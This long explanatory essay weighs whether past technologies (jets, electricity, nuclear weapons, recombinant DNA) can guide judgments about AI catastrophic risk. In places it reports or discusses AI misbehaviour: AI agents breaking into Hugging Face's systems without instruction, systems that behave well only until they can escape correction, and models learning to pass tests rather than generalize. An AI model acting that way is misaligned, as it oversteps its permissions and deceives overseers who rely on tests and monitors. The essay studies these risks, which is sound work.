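The rule assumes that the event has the same unknown chance, p, in every trial, and that at the start every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the event has never happened, each value of p gets a weight of (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the probability of n trials without it. The estimate is the weighted average of p, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

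∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

No technology has destroyed humanity, so s is 0. The value of n depends on how we count. The counts below are rough and only illustrate the method.

| What counts as a trial | n | Estimated chance that the next one destroys humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies at least as intelligent as people | 0 | 50% |
| Technologies that people seriously feared could end humanity, such as nuclear weapons, engineered germs and particle colliders | 3 | 20% |
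| Technologies that transformed whole economies, such as steam power and electricity | 25 | 3.7% |
| Major inventions of every kind | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Patented inventions | 10 million | 0.00001% |

The history is the same in every row, yet the highest estimate is five million times the lowest. This is the reference class problem again, in an extreme form, because none of the classes contains a disaster that would help in choosing between them.

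The estimates in the top rows are high mainly because of Laplace's starting assumption. With no trials, that assumption gives 50%, which is just the average of every number between 0 and 1 and not a finding about AI. The bottom rows break the assumption that every trial carries the same risk. Zip fasteners could not have destroyed humanity, so counting them lowers the estimate without adding any information about AGI.

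Counting years instead of inventions doesn't solve the problem. If an event has not happened in n years, the same assumptions give a chance of m ÷ (n + m + 1) that it will happen in the next m years. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, which makes the chance of extinction in the next century about 0.05%. If we start the count in 1945, when people first had nuclear weapons, the chance is 55%. Few people would accept 55%, but the 0.05% figure is based largely on years when nobody had a technology capable of killing everyone.

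### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers think that even a perfect count would mislead us. Human extinction can't appear in our historical record, because nobody would be left to observe it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes very destructive events seem rarer than they are.

Ćirković and colleagues use a simple model of a huge volcanic eruption. Suppose that in a given period the chance of an eruption is 50%, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. Counting the 500 planets with no eruption, 550 would still have people to study the past. On only 50 of them, or about 9%, would people find an eruption in the record. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. The gap is larger for deadlier events, so the researchers say we should have "no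 confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

Their paper is mainly about natural hazards, and they note that it is generally hard to learn about man-made ones from the distant past. Others have applied the idea to the Cold War, suggesting that its many nuclear near misses look survivable only because we are among the survivors. The effect is probably small in that case, because even a full nuclear war would very likely have left somebody alive. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving a catastrophe, the same calculation would give a factor of 1.06 instead of 5.5.

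In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) rejects the inference altogether. Thomas argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether we could have had different evidence. Life's long survival is evidence that deadly events are rare, and correcting the record upwards by 5.5 leaves that evidence out.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters. Suppose that every eruption is fatal, and that the chance of one in each period is either 1% or 50%. A planet has a 90% chance of surviving ten periods if the lower figure is right and about a 0.1% chance if the higher one is. Survivors would see no past eruptions in either case, but survival is about 900 times as likely if eruptions are rare. A survivor who initially thought the two figures equally likely should now be more than 99% sure of the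 lower one.

Thomas accepts that if the chance of an eruption were 50%, survivors would tend to find a lower rate in their past. But it is a mistake to infer a true chance of 50% from a record of 9%, because at 50% the planet would have been far less likely to last long enough to have such a record. He compares this to a doctor who hears that a patient has tested negative for a disease and forgets how common the disease was before the test.

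He also imagines Jill, a Martian who has watched the Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen humanity die out, so she can estimate the danger from the record in the ordinary way. Jack, on Earth, knows the same facts about eruptions. He knows only one thing more, that he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change his estimate.

Thomas expects some philosophers to disagree, because they hold different views about what people can infer from their own existence. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay that describes itself as "extremely uncertain", also argues against correcting estimates of catastrophe in this way. Thomas's case seems stronger than the case for the shadow, mainly because the latter works only if we ignore our knowledge that humanity is still here.

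If Thomas is right, humanity's survival is evidence that earlier technologies were unlikely to kill everyone, and people who worry about AI can't dismiss it as a selection effect, as they can LeCun's examples. But his model, like Laplace's rule, assumes that the danger stays the same from one trial to the next. Thomas points out that if ten people chosen at random in their youth all follow a Mediterranean diet and live to 100, that is good evidence for the diet. Their long lives would not be evidence for or against a drug that none of them had taken.

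## Can a technology be made safe before it exists?

Some of the work of making a technology safe can be done before it exists. Physicists and biologists have dealt sensibly with some dangers before encountering them, mostly where they already had good theories of what might go wrong. Nobody has such a theory for AGI. Much of the work therefore has to wait, so the argument from prematurity is partly right, but it is weaker than it used to be because researchers can now experiment on precursor systems. They can't yet tell how many of their findings will hold for a system strong enough to resist correction.

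### LeCun's jet engines

Yann LeCun has compared worrying now about how to control superhuman AI to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. A French engineer applied for a patent on a turbojet in 1921, but nobody ran one until 1937. Someone who set out in 1920 to make jets safe would have had no working design or failures to study.

LeCun explained the comparison more fully in *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 TIME interview. Some people fear that somebody will switch on a superintelligent system, get one detail slightly wrong and immediately lose control of it. He compared this to building the first transatlantic jet and sending a thousand people across the ocean in it without testing it, which nobody would be stupid enough to do. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, he said, but designing a reliable one takes expertise,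 and nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system yet.

He claims that safety work achieves little without a design, and that once a design exists, engineers will make the technology safe through iterative refinement, by using it, watching it fail and correcting it. You could accept the first claim and reject the second, for instance because you think the first serious failure would leave no chance to correct the technology.

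Yoshua Bengio, who has often debated LeCun, rejects both in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He writes that nobody can be sure AGI won't come from adding "some trick" to current methods. Laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up, so a government that waits for the design may have no time left to act. As for refinement, he points out that legislators constantly patch laws after companies find loopholes, and he doubts that people would get many rounds of patching against a system cleverer than the best legal team.

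LeCun has done some early safety work himself. He told TIME that engineers could hard-wire objectives into an AI system so that it could not produce an output that broke them. He still held this view in a 2025 talk, which Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises as a plan for systems that are "safe by construction". Nobody has built a superintelligent system of this kind, but LeCun could fairly reply that he is proposing a design, and that safety work should begin with the design. He would then have no objection to starting early with a design in mind, and researchers who expect AGI to resemble today's systems have one too.

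LeCun made an earlier version of this comparison in 2016, when he wrote that a machine could take over the world only after many stupid engineering mistakes, as if somebody had built a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, answered that LeCun was arguing against a fear of malevolent machines, which hardly anyone held. He said the actual worry was about side effects, and quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell on how they arise. If a system can adjust n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining n − k to extreme values, because doing so doesn't count against the objective. For example, a traffic system that must minimise journey times, with no mention of pedestrians, might leave them no time to cross. A missing variable is harder to notice than missing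 brakes, because the system still does very well at the task it was given.

### Will milder dangers come first?

A related reason for calm comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote that before any really dangerous machines there will be "somewhat less intelligent and belligerent" ones, before those grumpy ones, and before those merely annoying ones. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier quotes him with approval and adds that people will see new security risks coming long before they arrive. Schneier was explaining why he had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He took the risk seriously but did not expect extinction.

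Brooks is probably right that milder machines will come before more dangerous ones. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. This looks like an example of the milder kind. It was a warning, though people disagree about what it was a warning of. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. He called them "totally preventable" and blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have contained the agents.

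If LeCun is right about the sandboxes, the incident counts against the argument from prematurity, because engineers could have built better sandboxes beforehand without knowing anything about how AGI will work.

The idea that milder dangers come first also assumes that mild machines will misbehave in roughly the same way as dangerous ones. An annoying machine gives useful warning of a belligerent one if both have the same tendencies and differ only in strength. But if a system behaves well only while people can still correct it, the machines that come just before the dangerous ones might behave unusually well.

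LeCun repeated his comparison in Seoul on 12 October 2026. Park (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He argued that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to rule humanity. He also said that current AI is not clever enough to control people. This version is more optimistic than his earlier claim that AI could become as safe as jets. It also depends on safety standards, which someone has to write before the systems they cover go into use.

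He is less confident about the AI agents companies are selling now. At a lecture in April 2026, he said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their own actions, and that this "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026).

### What it took to make jets safe

Aviation is a good example of iterative refinement and of the deaths it can involve. In 1929 there were 51 fatal accidents on commercial aeroplanes, about one for every million miles flown. Downer, in *Book Review*, calculates that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's interview pointing out that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error he praised.

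The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, shows why tests were not enough. It entered service in 1952. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air within three months of each other, killing all 56 people on board. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate flights, until the metal cracked at the corner of a window.

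De Havilland had tested for this. In 1953, a section of cabin had survived more than 15,000 cycles of pressure, while the two lost aircraft had made only about 1,300 and 900 flights. But the engineers had earlier put that section under much higher pressure to check its strength. This had slightly stretched the metal at the weakest points, making it more resistant to cracking than the metal in the aircraft.

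John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, regards this kind of gap as unavoidable. He calls it the problem of relevance in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017). A test is informative only if it resembles real use in every way that matters, and nobody can list them all. In his earlier paper *Anatomy of a disaster*, he rejects the principle that every failure comes from an error somebody could have foreseen.

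The problem becomes severe when a system must almost never fail. Regulators commonly require critical parts of an airliner to average at least a billion hours between failures. One part on a test bench would have to run for over 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. Even that would not be enough. If failures come at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is:

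e^(−λT)

A part that only just meets the standard has a failure rate λ of one per billion hours. Its chance of running a billion hours without failing is e⁻¹, or 37%, and a part slightly below the standard would have nearly the same chance. To be 95% confident that a part meets the standard, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, since e⁻³ is about 5%.

Engineers get around this partly by fitting spares. If one component has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a given period, two that fail independently have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing. Engineers can establish the first figure by testing and calculate the second by multiplying. But this works only if the failures are independent, and two identical engines can both fail because they share a fuel supply or fly into the same flock of birds.

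Yet airliners are about as reliable as the calculations predict. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) explains this by arguing that the industry's real methods differ from its official ones. Engineers test and calculate what they can, then remove the remaining uncertainty by studying crashes and near misses for details their tests missed. This requires large numbers of nearly identical aircraft, so that a lesson from one applies to the rest. It also requires manufacturers to give up attractive innovations, because a new material or layout makes some of the old experience irrelevant. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer describes the process as a painful, expensive, decades-long grind.

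The table shows how long different fleets would take to collect a billion hours. The fleet sizes and hours of use are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| What is running | Time to collect a billion hours |
|---|---|
| One part on a test bench | 114,000 years |
| 1,000 parts on test benches | 114 years |
| 400 nuclear reactors, running all year | 285 years |
| 10,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year | 33 years |
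| An AI assistant that people use for 10 million hours a day | 100 days |

Reactors have no adequate service record because there are too few of them and their designs vary too much. Concorde had the same problem. Only 14 carried paying passengers, and a single crash in 2000 turned a perfect record into one of the worst crash rates of any airliner. Downer concludes that success with airliners gives little reason to trust predictions about reactors, even though officials in both industries carry out similar-looking assessments. More generally, when a technology's failures would do the most harm, people often cannot learn from enough of them to make it safe.

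The last row of the table seems to favour LeCun. AI companies run many identical copies of a system and can collect experience far faster than airlines. This helps with everyday faults, such as wrong answers or careless mistakes in software, many of which developers can correct within weeks.

Operating experience helps much less with loss of control. AI companies replace their models every few months, whereas airliner manufacturers kept their designs stable for decades. And just as a billion hours of taxiing would not show that an aircraft can fly, hours of use do not show what an AI system would do with a realistic chance of escaping human control if it has never had one.

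Aviation offers a way to extend trust gradually. American regulators long kept most twin-engined airliners within an hour's flight of an airport. In 1985 they began to allow some of them to fly up to two hours away, and in 1988 up to three, as the engines built up a good record. Governments could expand what AI systems are allowed to do in the same way, provided that each step is small enough for people to survive if it turns out to be a mistake.

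The comparison with 1920 also leaves out useful work that people had already done. Britain appointed its first inspector of air accidents in 1915. An international convention signed in Paris in 1919 required aircraft that crossed borders to carry certificates of airworthiness. None of the people involved knew how a turbojet would work, but when the Comets broke up, Britain had decades of practice at investigating crashes and the power to ground the aircraft. Bengio wants this kind of early preparation, which didn't require a design for the later aircraft.

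### When the thinking came first

Some scientists have worked on a danger before anyone could observe it. Three well-known cases come from nuclear physics and genetics.

In September 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee in London, read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard soon realised that an element that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. If each reaction sets off k more on average, one reaction leads to about kⁿ reactions after n steps, a number that grows without limit when k is greater than 1. With k = 2, about 80 steps would split roughly a kilogram of uranium.

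Szilard did not know which element could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He applied for patents in 1934 and assigned one to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. His experiments failed for years, and on 21 December 1938 he suggested that the Admiralty withdraw the patent. That week, two chemists in Berlin submitted evidence that neutrons could split uranium.

In March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn found that uranium gives off extra neutrons when it splits. Szilard asked other physicists to keep such results secret from Germany. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but a group in Paris published its own measurements. Within days of its April paper, German scientists were alerting their government. In August Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard had helped write, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb.

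Szilard's six years of foresight achieved less than his admirers sometimes imply. His early attempt at secrecy failed, and the letter to Roosevelt did not make the technology safer but encouraged the United States to start work on a bomb. However, he had thought about chain reactions for so long that he understood what the discovery of fission in Berlin meant as soon as he heard of it. He also knew precisely what to test, which was whether k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another, could exceed 1, and he had an experiment that could test it.

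In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei fuse, with each fusion heating the air enough to cause more. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the argument in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946).

A nuclear fire could spread only if fusion heated the air faster than the air lost energy. Very hot air loses energy quickly because its electrons give off radiation, most of which escapes. Both the heating and this loss rise with the square of the air's density, so their ratio depends mainly on temperature. The physicists did not know exactly how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate close to the highest that seemed physically possible. Even at the most dangerous temperature, the losses were about 1.6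 times the gains. This figure leaves out other effects that would have cooled the air further.

This is probably the best example of people using calculation to rule out a catastrophe that nobody could have ruled out by trial and error. Konopinski and his colleagues still wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental data made further work "highly desirable".

Their caution was reasonable, because the same laboratory later got a different calculation badly wrong. In 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that its designers expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium that they had treated as inert took part in the reaction. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The yield was two and a half times the prediction, an error larger than the safety margin of 1.6 in the report on the atmosphere.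 The two figures are not directly comparable, since only the assumptions about nitrogen were deliberately pessimistic, but the test showed that even excellent physicists with a good theory can overlook a reaction.

The third case began in the early 1970s, when the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists objected that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments of this kind, and as far as anyone knows, the researchers did.

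About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should happen next. They agreed that most of the work could resume if each experiment had protection to match its estimated risk. This protection included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They advised against a few kinds of experiment, including any with the most dangerous microbes. The American government issued detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, after experiments on mice and general experience suggested the danger was small.

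Asilomar showed that scientists could pause their own work, agree on precautions and later loosen them when the evidence allowed. But the precautions probably didn't prevent an epidemic, because the research probably wouldn't have caused one. Asilomar is also only a partial example of making a technology safe before it exists, since biologists had been joining DNA from different species since 1972. They were working with a small, early version of the technology they feared, much as AI researchers are now.

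The scientists in all three cases had much more theory to work with than AI researchers do. Szilard knew the exact condition for a chain reaction. The Los Alamos physicists could put an upper limit on the energy from fusion. At Asilomar, microbiologists knew how *E. coli* lives, what it needs to survive and how laboratories had contained far more dangerous germs. No known equation gives the level of ability at which an AI system could escape human control, and nobody can put an upper limit on how far its aims might differ from what its makers intended.

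Konopinski and his colleagues did their calculation because somebody had raised the alarm, and biologists did the experiments on mice for the same reason. LeCun could take this history as support for waiting until there is a theory, but scientists who had waited for a complete theory might never have developed the part that dealt with safety. Some useful steps also needed little theory. Berg could postpone his experiment without estimating the risk, simply because he felt he could not rule it out.

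### Experiments on today's AI

The premise that nobody knows how engineers will build AGI is still true, but less so than when LeCun first used his comparison. He still defends the premise. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but thinks this will take "a few conceptual breakthroughs" beyond the language models that most companies are building. If he is right, safety research on language models may be like studying propellers to prepare for jets. Only some of it, such as accident investigation, would carry over.

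Researchers can now run experiments that were impossible in 2016. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published one of the most encouraging, *Teaching Claude Why*, in May 2026. It tested whether good behaviour learned in one setting would carry over to very different ones. They trained older versions of the company's model Claude in several ways, then compared how often each version misbehaved in fictional dilemmas and how it did in separate audits.

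Training a model on cases that closely resembled the test dilemmas improved its score on the test but not its results in the audits, so it had apparently learned little more than how to pass that test. Training it to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked much better and reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the test put the model itself in the dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories in which AI systems behave well.

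Nobody could have worked out this result in advance by thinking about AGI, and it gives developers something specific to do, so it counts against the claim that safety work must wait. But the models were old, the dilemmas were fictional, and the experiment examined what carries over from one situation to another, not from a weaker model to a much stronger one.

Others at Anthropic are less optimistic that alignment training carries over even from one situation to another. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, writing for the team that studies the inner workings of the company's models, said that this training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was describing what often happens, which is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carry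 over and one does not.

In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

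METR's reasoning matters for the argument from prematurity because limited ability is the one protection that disappears as AI improves. If a weak model would pass a safety test as often with bad aims as with good ones, because it could do little harm either way, passing is no evidence about its aims. But if it would pass 95% of the time with good aims and only 30% with bad ones, because it is too clumsy to hide them, passing roughly triples the odds that its aims are good. Tests on today's models probably fall between these cases, and they become less informative as models get better at recognising tests.

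A stronger model may also differ from a weaker one in ways that nobody thought to test. This is Downer's problem of relevance again. De Havilland's engineers faced it even when they tested a piece of the aircraft itself. An AI developer has to make a larger inference, from one model to a different and more capable one.

Developers can at least measure how well their findings carry over from one model to the next. Before training a new model, a company could write down which findings from the old one it expects to hold, then check them and publish the number that failed. If most of these predictions held over several generations, they would support LeCun's confidence in refinement much better than a comparison with jets can. Predictions about the first model able to resist correction would be the hardest to check, because if they failed, people might no longer be able to correct the mistake.

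## Is advanced AI enough like electricity, computers or nuclear weapons for their history to apply?

American factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, but the first atomic bomb used in war destroyed most of Hiroshima. People who compare AI with electricity tend to expect time to adjust, unlike those who compare it with the bomb. Supporters of the argument from no precedent reject both comparisons because they think AGI will differ from every earlier technology in the ways that matter.

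Whether AI is similar enough to an earlier technology depends on what we want to predict. AI could be enough like electricity for us to predict how slowly hospitals will adopt it, but too different for us to predict whether people will stay in control of it.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for judging AI by the history of technology is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They assume that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for well-established patterns to apply, so people who think it is different have to provide specific evidence.

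Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a decision by a person or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often along with changes to firms, social norms and laws. They think most of AI's benefits and risks come from its use, so even very fast invention would not transform the economy suddenly.

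Electricity is their main precedent. According to the economist Paul David, the benefits of electric power had still not shown up in productivity statistics nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they laid out the whole factory around the production line, gave workers more freedom, and changed how they hired and trained people. They could find out what worked only by experimenting.

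Narayanan and Kapoor see similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, for instance to set insurance prices or assess criminals, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool for detecting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which indicated sepsis in old records but was useless for an early warning.

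They expect people to control AI in familiar ways because companies won't give a system important decisions until it has handled less important ones well. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something bigger. For systems already in use, they recommend methods engineers know well, such as audits, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit, and giving each system access only to what it needs. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of supervision.

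They also think carelessness is usually bad for business. Among companies working on self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They accept that social media went worse, partly because harm from a news feed is much harder to prove than harm from a car.

The argument from early tests is weakest for a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine the inside of a system and that better AI also helps people detect deception. They may be right, but the history of electricity and cars doesn't support their view, because engineers never had to worry that a dynamo was deceiving them during an inspection.

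### The case for an abnormal technology

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects much faster change. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) predicts that within two to ten years AI will start to improve itself in a loop that ends in superintelligence. The paper objects to six parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay.

They first object that hospitals buying sepsis software are among the most cautious users of AI, while the boldest users will set the pace. They cite surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure hours of use. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both sets of figures can be right, because a doctor who asks one question a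 month still counts as a user. Hours are the better guide to productivity, though a single conversation could influence a very large decision.

The group also thinks that only AI companies, governments and armed forces need to adopt AI quickly for it to change the world. This is a strong objection to using electricity as a precedent. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories, but an AI company is already organised around AI and can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works.

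The two sides also disagree about what limits the speed of AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing itself, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because cars can't be allowed to learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so the two decades reflect how inefficiently today's AI learns from experience. One reader of the reply objected that teenagers may be adapting skills that evolution built into them, in which case their training includes evolution and took far longer than twenty hours.

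Neither side expects a sudden jump. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that progress will be continuous but expects it to be extremely steep, and therefore still dangerous. Hanson is calm because innovation rarely comes in big jumps, but the AI Futures Project's forecast doesn't depend on one.

A third dispute is over whether the concept of superintelligence makes sense. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can rank species on a single scale of intelligence. The AI Futures Project answers that size has several dimensions too, yet a jumbo jet is plainly bigger than a person. Narayanan and Kapoor also make the more testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their critics see no reason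 why the limit should be at the level of today's best humans. They point out that somebody in 1980 might have put the limit on forecasting at the level of professional pundits, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock later found amateurs who did better.

The fourth objection bears most directly on phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor would deal with AI-written phishing mainly through email filters, browser warnings and other defences that worked against human criminals, and they expect similar defences to help against misaligned AI. The AI Futures Project replies that such defences work against ordinary criminals but not against a determined spy agency. Spy agencies themselves have excellent computer security and still check whether their own staff are loyal. The group accepts that supervision can work while AI is near human level, and it values the extra time this would provide.

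Fifth, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research might show that it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They say nuclear war is different because its risk comes from an unknowable future. Their critics reply that forecasters can't agree on nuclear war either. The middle half of forecasts on Metaculus put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 between 16% and 40%. The asteroid also seems a poor example to support giving speculative risks a low priority, since astronomers responded to the 2% estimate by observing it more closely.

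The last disagreement is about when to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will be better able to prepare for the next stage once the world they describe has arrived. The AI Futures Project would start early even if the danger were decades away, and cites antibiotics, which doctors overprescribed for years before resistant bacteria became a crisis. The two sides agree on many precautions, including protection for whistleblowers and compulsory incident reports, but disagree where precautions conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor want to make powerful AI widely available so that no company or government controls too much of it, and they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to contain.

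Later in 2025, members of both teams published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it were built and put to use in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor still thought such a system was a long way off. On this view, though, the history of electricity applies to the AI of the coming years but not to the strong AGI that most worries their opponents.

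### Signs of a break with the past

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five signs that AI has broken with the usual pattern of technological change:

- simple trends stop predicting how well AI systems perform;
- AI systems substantially improve their own development without human oversight;
- harm grows faster than audits and other safeguards can reduce it;
- computing power, energy and data no longer hold progress back;
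- AI overwhelms labour markets, schools and courts within months, when they need years to adapt.

In 2025 Makrehchi found evidence both for and against seeing AI as an ordinary technology. Simple trends still predicted performance fairly well, and costs and engineering limits still held back progress. But large models were surprisingly good at a wide range of tasks, and a safety failure could now spread around the world in hours instead of years.

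The second sign matters most for this dispute, because the AI Futures Project's forecast depends on AI improving itself. Both sides agree that AI companies already use AI heavily in their own research. This use does not yet amount to the sign Makrehchi describes, because people can still direct and check the work.

Slow adoption of AI would support Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about the economy more than their view that risk comes mainly from widespread use, because AI can do harm before it is widely used. For example, OpenAI agents were able to break into Hugging Face in July 2026 without hospitals or factories adopting them first.

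Makrehchi also argues that history contains no true breaks, because societies eventually absorbed even the largest changes into new institutions. His examples include printing, the Black Death, nuclear weapons and the exchange of people, crops and diseases that followed Columbus's voyage of 1492. The last example offers little reassurance, because European states absorbed the exchange but the Aztec and Inca empires did not survive it. Makrehchi expects AI's typical effects to be manageable but says its rare worst cases could be exceptions.

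### Nuclear weapons as a model

People who want governments to control AI often turn to nuclear history. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 academic and policy works that use it to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works, then followed up their references. Each work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI, draw explicitly on nuclear history, institutions or theory, and make recommendations. Hatz excluded works that mentioned the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory.

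These rules make sense for a survey of lessons, but they favour authors who found the comparison useful. The review would probably have left out someone who looked at nuclear history and concluded that it held no lessons for AI. The review can therefore show what people have learned from the comparison, but not how often those lessons are right.

The 43 works deal with four problems:

- **The early years of a powerful technology.** Several authors study the period when physicists such as Szilard tried to keep their results secret, and the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.
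- **Rivalry between states.** One proposal adapts nuclear deterrence, so that a country racing for superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to sabotage its computers. Another group modelled a technology race and found that spending on safety can sometimes increase the danger, by encouraging countries to use immature systems sooner.
- **International bodies and treaties.** Many authors discuss a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, but most also stress how much harder software is to inspect.
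- **Safety rules within one country.** Some authors want AI developers to prove that their risks are below a set limit before they go ahead, as nuclear operators must.

The main objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons are that AI has far more uses, consists largely of software, comes mostly from private companies and changes quickly. Countries also disagree about its dangers, whereas everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think these differences outweigh the similarities. A nuclear power station can run without making bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can distinguish civilian from military use fairly clearly. They would have no such distinction for an AI system that can help a chemist design either a medicine or a nerve agent. The AI industry is also much less centralised, with companies building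 51 notable models in 2023 and governments building two.

Klyman and Piliero see one useful similarity between AI and nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes rare materials, and training a leading AI model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few countries can make. One work in Hatz's review argues that inspectors could verify AI treaties about as well as nuclear ones if they concentrated on the chips. But unlike uranium, chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them. Once somebody publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with suitable computers can run the model.

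Hatz concludes that comparing AI to nuclear weapons can be valuable even if the two are not closely alike, because the comparison provides concepts, helps identify policies that will fail and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. This is convincing for the concepts and the bold proposals, since neither has to be evidence of what will happen. But a warning that a policy will fail needs to rest on a relevant similarity. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a good warning because the relevant similarity is in how governments behave. Rivals will probably reject a treaty that locks in one country's lead, whether it covers uranium or chips.

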